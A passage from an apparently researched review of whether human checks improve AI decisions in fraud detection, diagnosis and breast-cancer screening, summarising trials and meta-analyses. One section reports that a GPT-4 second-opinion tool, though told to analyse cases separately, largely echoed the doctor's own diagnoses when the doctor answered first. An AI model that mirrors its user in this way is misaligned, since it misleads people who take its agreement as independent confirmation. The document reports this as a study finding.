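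The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this reduced the cost of errors by 16% to 19% compared with the AI alone. Two more complex methods predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly, but both did worse than random assignment. The researchers suggest that there were too few examples of fraud to predict individual mistakes well. One of the two methods did beat random assignment when every analyst on the team had simpler habits, such as following the AI's score closely.

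Shared mistakes also made human checks less useful in the simulation. Under random assignment, a team of ordinary analysts reduced the cost of errors by about 20%, while a team that relied heavily on the AI's score reduced it by about 11%, although the researchers had given both teams similar accuracy.

A later method from the same company did better. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trained one model on the past decisions of nine simulated analysts. The model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, giving more weight to costlier errors. A solver then assigns cases in batches so that no analyst exceeds their workload limit. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

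In one typical scenario, errors were equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds per 100 alerts when the AI decided alone. This fell to 4.0 when alerts were shared randomly between the analysts and the AI, and to 3.4 with the new method. Most of the gain over random sharing disappeared in the scenario where false alarms were given the least weight and there were the fewest alerts. The analysts were artificial, and their errors followed a formula that the researchers chose. Real analysts get tired, learn and change their habits, so their past decisions may predict their future ones less well.

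Assigning cases by skill also makes it harder to judge staff fairly. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate may look worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases from time to time, which would also provide better data for retraining the system.

### Does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the common assumption that a person and an AI will correct each other's mistakes and so do better together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

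| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better on average with AI help, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. These losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers of scans, payments and alerts do. There was a gain in tasks where people created content, such as text or images, but it came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

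The relevant comparison depends on the available alternatives. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis needs to know whether the AI helps the doctor, and the first row of the table is encouraging on that question. A company deciding whether to add a reviewer to an automated system needs to know whether the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

In two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, human checking made the results less accurate than the AI alone on one and more accurate on the other. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. On the other task, identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To raise the score from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least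 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases, a catch rate of at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average result was +0.22, but this was far too uncertain to show a benefit. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against having a person review everything, but it provides little evidence about sending people only selected cases.

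*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same research and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A typical experiment gave people about 30 cases and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI teams differed from the better of the two alone by an average of +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Where people also saw explanations of the AI's output, the average difference was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

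Those comparisons are between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. The tasks with feedback might have suited people better for some other reason. Even if feedback helps, not every workplace can provide it. An analyst who declines a payment never learns whether the decision was right, and Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

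### Dividing the cases between people and AI

The most detailed study of whether to combine or divide the work comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

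The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

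Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the radiologists used the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. A radiologist who suspects a faint shadow, and then sees that the AI gives it a moderate score, may feel that the AI has independently confirmed the suspicion, when both may be reacting to the same ambiguous shadow. According to the researchers' model, underweighting the AI would only have made its help less useful, while the double counting made the radiologists worse in some cases.

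The researchers then calculated the best way to divide the work. For most patients, it was better for the radiologist or the AI to decide alone than for the radiologist to decide with the AI's help. If missing a disease was very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases. This division would reduce the cost of errors and save about half the spending on radiologists' time, compared with having unassisted radiologists read everything. If radiologists learned to combine the two sources of information correctly, it would be worth having them work with the AI on many more cases.

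No hospital tested this division of work, and the experiment used an AI from 2019. But *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) did test such a policy, with members of the public checking facts. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to design several arrangements and tested them on new participants. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while participants could search the web.

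| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI gave the best results, although the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference. In the best arrangement, people decided only the statements that the AI gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

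The right division of decisions between people and AI changes as AI improves. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, people should still decide some statements, but many fewer. The result would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate covers one task and people without special expertise, but it shows that a review band set for one model can be much too wide for its successor.

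### Checks that serve other purposes

An organisation may want a human check even if it does not make decisions more accurate. One reason is contestability, people's ability to challenge decisions that affect them. Another is that someone should be responsible for a serious decision such as an arrest. A person may also notice that the AI has stopped working well because the world has changed. In some cases the law requires human involvement whatever the calculation shows.

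These are good reasons, but having a person approve each output before it takes effect may serve none of them well. Someone who wants to contest a decision often has information that a reviewer usually doesn't have beforehand, such as a receipt or an explanation of an unusual purchase. An appeal to a person who can reverse the decision serves this purpose better. It may also do well under the formula, because people who appeal are more likely than average to have a real complaint, and they give the reviewer information the AI did not have. However, appeals only correct errors that someone notices and has a reason to report, and a fraudster whose payment goes through has no reason to report it.

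Reviewers should be held responsible for an outcome only if they can influence it, which requires time, access to the evidence and authority to disagree. A person with a few seconds per case and no such authority can be blamed for an error but has little chance of preventing it. The managers who choose the threshold and the number of staff should answer for those choices, because they largely determine how many errors get through.

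Reviewers need to see a random sample of all the AI's outputs, including the confident ones, to detect changes in its performance. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their methods in response to detection systems. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, it will never appear in a queue of uncertain cases. In a random sample of 500 approved payments, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would increase the expected number of errors from 5 to 15, enough to prompt an investigation. Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. Very rare errors require a much larger sample, since 500 cases will usually contain no example of an error that occurs once in 10,000.

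Checking such a sample costs much less than checking every case. In the example with p at 5%, checking every case has a net cost of 13.5 per case, while checking a random 2% has a net cost of 0.27 averaged over all cases.

Another reason for human checks is to keep people able to do the work if the AI fails. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that chooses how much to spend on its reviewers' skills. With the best automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it keeps up the practice and detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured. Reviewing the AI's outputs may not prevent the loss of skill, because the AI still detects much of what reviewers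 would otherwise have to notice themselves. Practice without the AI, on real cases or in simulations, is a more direct way to preserve skill. Regulators already require regular practice in some other jobs. For example, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence.

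## Does human review make AI-assisted diagnosis safer?

Doctors checking an AI's diagnoses often failed to correct its mistakes in experiments where researchers planted errors in its advice. But when radiologists at screening clinics in Sweden and Germany used a real AI to help read ordinary patients' scans, they found more breast cancers without a clear increase in false alarms.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

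Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which the physicians could consult or ignore, and they could also use their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

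*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease, and cited a test of the muscles' electrical activity. The case given to the physicians included no such test, so anyone who compared it with the advice could have noticed that something was wrong.

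Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed. Participants who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

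These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on those, it lost about 28 points on each case with a planted error. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial measures the harm done by errors in the AI's advice, not the harm done by using AI, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without AI. Unaided physicians might have scored lower than both groups. All the physicians also took the course, so the trial can't show whether training made them less likely to accept the errors, only that it did not prevent the problem.

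An earlier American experiment did include an unaided baseline. Bihorac reports that Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 states cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to reverse the drop, and this information doesn't tell a doctor whether the model interpreted those areas correctly.

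Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, presented as the output of a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The last column is their average, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions for those 40 mammograms.

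| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The middle column of figures is the catch rate. Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. Review by the most experienced group left accuracy at about that level, and review by the other groups lowered it. All of that loss came from radiologists changing correct suggestions to wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists, for example, changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions, which lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, while their corrections of wrong suggestions raised it by only 6. Some of those changes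 may have been minor, since two competent radiologists can reasonably put the same image in neighbouring categories.

A follow-up, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), separated the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the images by having nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without an AI's marks. The AI had marked some harmless features as possible aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that bad advice doesn't affect experts, and it did affect those in the mammogram experiment. The tasks also differed, because an expert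 can inspect a marked spot and recognise a normal variation in the artery, while a suggested grade for a whole mammogram gives the reader no particular spot to check.

Doctors don't seem to discount advice because it comes from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist. Trusting the two equally is dangerous if the AI is less accurate than the specialist.

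### Doctor alone, AI alone, or both

Planted errors show how reviewers respond when the AI is wrong, but hospitals also need to know what happens with the errors an AI makes on its own. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this with 50 physicians and an unaltered language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Physicians who could use the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The problem in this trial was under-reliance, because the physicians had access to better answers than their own and mostly didn't benefit from them.

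In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases to test whether a better procedure would help. They built a version of GPT-4 that analyses a case separately from the doctor, then lists where the two agree and disagree and criticises each diagnosis. The doctor can question it before giving a final answer. Of the 70 American physicians in the trial, 27 saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, which showed how well doctors did without AI, and then saw the AI's analysis.

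| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI clearly improved on the doctor alone. The differences among the other three rows could be due to chance. When the doctors who had answered first revised their work after seeing the AI's advice, which contained no deliberately planted errors, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

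The trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved the AI's answers. Similarly, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. But written cases favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies use such static cases, whereas doctors in a consultation are still gathering information. A doctor who can ask another question or notice that the patient is short of breath may catch errors that can't be detected from a written case.

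Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion was less independent than it appeared. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% when the AI went first. The model followed the doctor even though it had been instructed to analyse the case separately. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice. Hiding the doctor's answer from the AI would avoid this, even if the doctor still answered first. However, in a heart-sound experiment that Bihorac cites, recording a judgement first did not improve overall accuracy.

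These trials used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A stronger model makes fewer errors for a doctor to catch, and those are likely to be harder to recognise. The scores above are therefore a poor guide to how much a doctor's review would add today, but there is little reason to expect it to add more on cases of this kind.

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence from practice is the MASAI trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European programmes. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to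 inspect.

About 90% of examinations in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. But a radiologist still read every examination, including those the AI scored lowest. The trial therefore compared two kinds of human review and can't show what would have happened without it.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The first row of the table comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review.

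| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

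The main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that it did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the criterion.

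The data do not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval is not entirely below 1. It ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the two procedures were equally good, chance alone would often produce a gap of 13 or more between counts of this size, so a gap of 11 is not unusual.

Lund University nevertheless announced the result as "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", under a headline about fewer missed cases. The figure is true of the women in the trial, but it is not good evidence that AI will reduce interval cancers elsewhere. An expert panel called the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). In a headline, ecancer also credited AI-supported screening with fewer aggressive and advanced cancers, but Gommers and colleagues presented those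 comparisons only as descriptive. The largest difference was in the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 interval cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group, and it could also be due to chance.

The evidence for improved sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The reported percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had nearly the same amount of cancer, yet within two years doctors had diagnosed about 65 more cases in the AI group.

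Many of those extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and finding these, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. The European panel thinks overdiagnosis is the less likely explanation because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but harmless tumours could also fit that description. Results from the women's next screening round should help, because fewer cancers should appear then if the extra ones were simply found early.

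*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (2026) found that radiologists at Norway's 16 breast centres spent about 9% of their working time reading screening images. Cutting readings by 44%, as in Sweden, would therefore free only about 4% of their time.

### The German study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger and less tightly controlled. It followed about 460,000 women, and 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates, at 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, did not clearly differ.

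The adjustment matters a great deal because the two groups contained different kinds of cases. Radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a convenient zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Without the correction, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4. The researchers tested their method in several ways and got similar answers, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

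More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in this study than in Sweden. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures for interval cancers.

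In the German viewer, the "normal" tag was visible from the start and could influence a radiologist's first judgement, whereas the safety net came too late to do so. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with no AI label. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may make use of automation bias by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women. This could be a benefit as long as the tag is nearly always right, but it also weakens the check on the few cancers that the software tags as normal.

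### Leaving images to the AI alone

If radiologists find so little in the images an AI tags as normal, a programme could stop showing them those images. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those examinations. Compared with standard reading, there would have been 57% fewer readings and 15% fewer recalls. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, almost the same gain as before. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations in the same way, even though they would have known that the easy ones had been removed.

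*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which every examination from 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, was assessed in two ways. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared examinations with scores of 1 to 7 without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. OncoDaily's article of the same title gives the detailed results.

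| | Two radiologists | AI clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI procedure found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. But it also increased recalls by 15%, above the researchers' limit of 5%, so it failed the non-inferiority test on recalls. That is about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The extra recalls came from the examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, since the AI recalled nobody by itself.

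The standard readers found 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed. In 11 of these cases, the AI gave a low score and no radiologist saw the images. In the other 13, two radiologists reviewed the images with AI support and decided against a recall, so more of the known misses happened with human review than without it.

Those 11 cancers were among 19,917 unread examinations, or about one in 1,800. Nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast. The rate was about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one in more than 5,000 for ordinary digital mammograms. If a programme wants humans to keep reading some low-risk images, tomosynthesis images are the obvious choice, at least with this version of the software.

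Human review was far more useful for the examinations with high scores. Transpara passed 11,384 examinations to the radiologists, who recalled about 1,720 of the women. They spared more than 9,600 women a recall but missed the 13 cancers mentioned above. For now, radiologists contribute mainly by deciding which suspicious images need further tests.

Because every woman in the study had both kinds of reading, doctors followed up cancers that either procedure had found. The researchers therefore could not compare interval cancers or tell how many women would have returned with symptoms if only the AI procedure had been used. They call for more work on the legal and safety questions before programmes leave images unread, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026).

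Another option is to replace only one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several combinations of radiologists and AI on the same women. One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found by about 6%.

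In Britain, researchers compared Google's mammography AI with the first of two human readers, using 115,973 past examinations and 39 months of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI had higher sensitivity than the human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran the AI at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. A poorly set threshold is more dangerous when no one reads the images that the AI clears, because the software could miss more cancers for months before anyone noticed.

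In late 2026, the National Health Service began recruiting for a much larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will test at 30 sites whether AI can replace the second human reader, as Yesil Science's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) describes. One person would still read each mammogram, so EDITH won't settle whether AI can safely clear women without a human reader.

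*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), a review of studies on AI-only clearance of chest X-rays, found that the AI could clear about 42% of X-rays on average, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. The review puts radiologists' sensitivity at 54% to 96%, depending on their experience and the disease. These figures come from different images, and the AI's task of separating normal from abnormal is easier than naming a disease. Still, they suggest that requiring a person to read every normal X-ray may prevent few errors.

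### Why the experiments and the screening trials disagree

The effect of AI advice on diagnosis depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Researchers use such high error rates because they would need a very large experiment to study rare errors. If errors in half the cases caused a loss of 14 points, errors in one case in twenty would cause a loss of about 1.4 points, provided that each error did the same damage. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used an AI without planted errors, doctors gained 7 to 10 points. AI advice can therefore help doctors overall even if it does harm whenever it is wrong.

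That calculation may make accurate systems look safer than they are. The prevalence effect could lower the catch rate as the AI improves, and real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones if doctors also struggle with the images the AI gets wrong. But planted errors can be unusually persuasive, since researchers may write a convincing argument for the wrong answer. None of these studies measured how often doctors catch an AI's real errors when those errors are as frequent as they are in a clinic.

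The answer also depends on what a wrong output can do. In the experiments, the AI proposes a diagnosis that the doctor can simply adopt. In the Swedish trial, the score mainly decided how many radiologists would read an examination, so a wrong score did not settle the diagnosis. If the AI gave a woman with cancer a score of 4, one radiologist still looked at the images and could recall her. If it gave a healthy woman a 10, two radiologists looked, and a recall would lead to more tests before any treatment.

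Redesigning the work does not guarantee this result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. With AI support, the average time per examination fell from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity rose by 28% but sensitivity fell by 7%, so the radiologists raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity rose. Individual patients can still be harmed when the average improves. Some of the 82 women with interval cancers in the trial's AI group may have had a tumour that the radiologist would have noticed without a reassuring score.

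In screening, radiologists may do more harm by rejecting correct alerts than by accepting wrong ones. Larsen and colleagues found that the version of Transpara used in Sweden gave the top score to 45% of the interval cancers in their Norwegian data. If Swedish radiologists had found all such cancers, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by nearly half. The trial's confidence interval rules out a fall that large. Some of those tumours may have been too faint for a radiologist to justify a recall even when the AI had marked them, and most examinations with a top score show no cancer. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of those women had cancer.

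## Does human review make fraud detection more accurate?

Human review makes fraud detection more accurate when reviewers have evidence that the computer did not use and can look at it before anyone loses money. Reviewers often lack such evidence or can't look at it in time. Professional analysts at an online merchant caught only about half of the fraud in the payments they checked, whether or not they saw the model's score. In Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain, staff took part in decisions that wrongly accused people of fraud or stopped their benefits.

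### A merchant's review band

The merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with sorts payments by score alone, a simpler method than learning to defer. Its analysts mainly review payments that score from 500 to 617 out of 1,000. These make up 14.7% of payments, and 15% of them are fraudulent.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' work because someone who approved every payment in the band without looking would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud.

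In the experiment, three professional analysts judged past payments whose outcomes the merchant already knew. The researchers varied what the analysts saw and used 500 payments for each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
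| Details and score | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 58–67 s | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Details, score and a random explanation | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Details, score and an irrelevant explanation | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Among 500 payments from the band, about 75 would be fraudulent and 425 honest. Without the score, the analysts would catch about 36 of the frauds and block about 79 honest payments. With it, they would catch about 37 frauds and block about 51 honest payments. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from blocking fewer honest payments.

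The last column of the table is what the researchers call percent dollar regret. It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what the merchant would have earned if every decision had been right. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the costs from the merchant's data and from conversations with the analysts. Take a payment of $100 from an honest customer. If the analyst approves it, the merchant earns $100 now and an expected $300 from later purchases. If the analyst declines it, the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business, an average loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, which allows for the goods, the fees, possible penalties from card processors and the risk of attracting more fraud. Over a set of payments:

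percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of honest payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

Missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate customer who was spending the same amount. The score mainly reduced the number of legitimate customers blocked, so the loss fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

The same formula gives a rough idea of whether the analysts are worth having. If fraudulent and honest payments are equally large on average, approving the whole band would lose about 13%, and declining all of it would lose 20%. Analysts who saw the score did about four percentage points better than approving everything, which is worth roughly $15 on an average payment of $100, for less than a minute's work. But the experiment didn't test the model deciding alone, for example by declining every payment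 above 560. A cut-off like that might achieve much of the same saving, so the experiment can't show that the analysts did better than the model would have.

Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague, and the share escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts could see the score. That accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The analysts' own work on each payment took about 6 seconds less. It is hard to tell whether they were right to escalate less, because the researchers assumed that senior analysts always reach the correct decision.

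### Explanations that raised confidence but not accuracy

The explanations listed the six facts about a payment that had most affected its score, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The researchers tested three common methods of producing these lists, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. None significantly changed the money lost, the accuracy or the share of payments escalated. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per payment. The analysts caught about 39% of the fraud with explanations and 49% without, but each condition contained so few frauds that this difference could be due to chance.

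Yet the analysts felt more certain. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions when they saw only the payment details, 24% when they also saw the score, and 27% to 36% when they had an explanation as well. If a company asked its staff whether the explanations helped, they would probably say yes.

The random and irrelevant explanations served as a kind of placebo. The random ones listed facts drawn at random from the model's inputs, and the irrelevant ones listed things like the last digit of the card number. With these explanations, the analysts reported less confidence and rated the information as worse, but they lost about as much money as with the real ones. If the real explanations had contained useful guidance, replacing them should have increased the losses.

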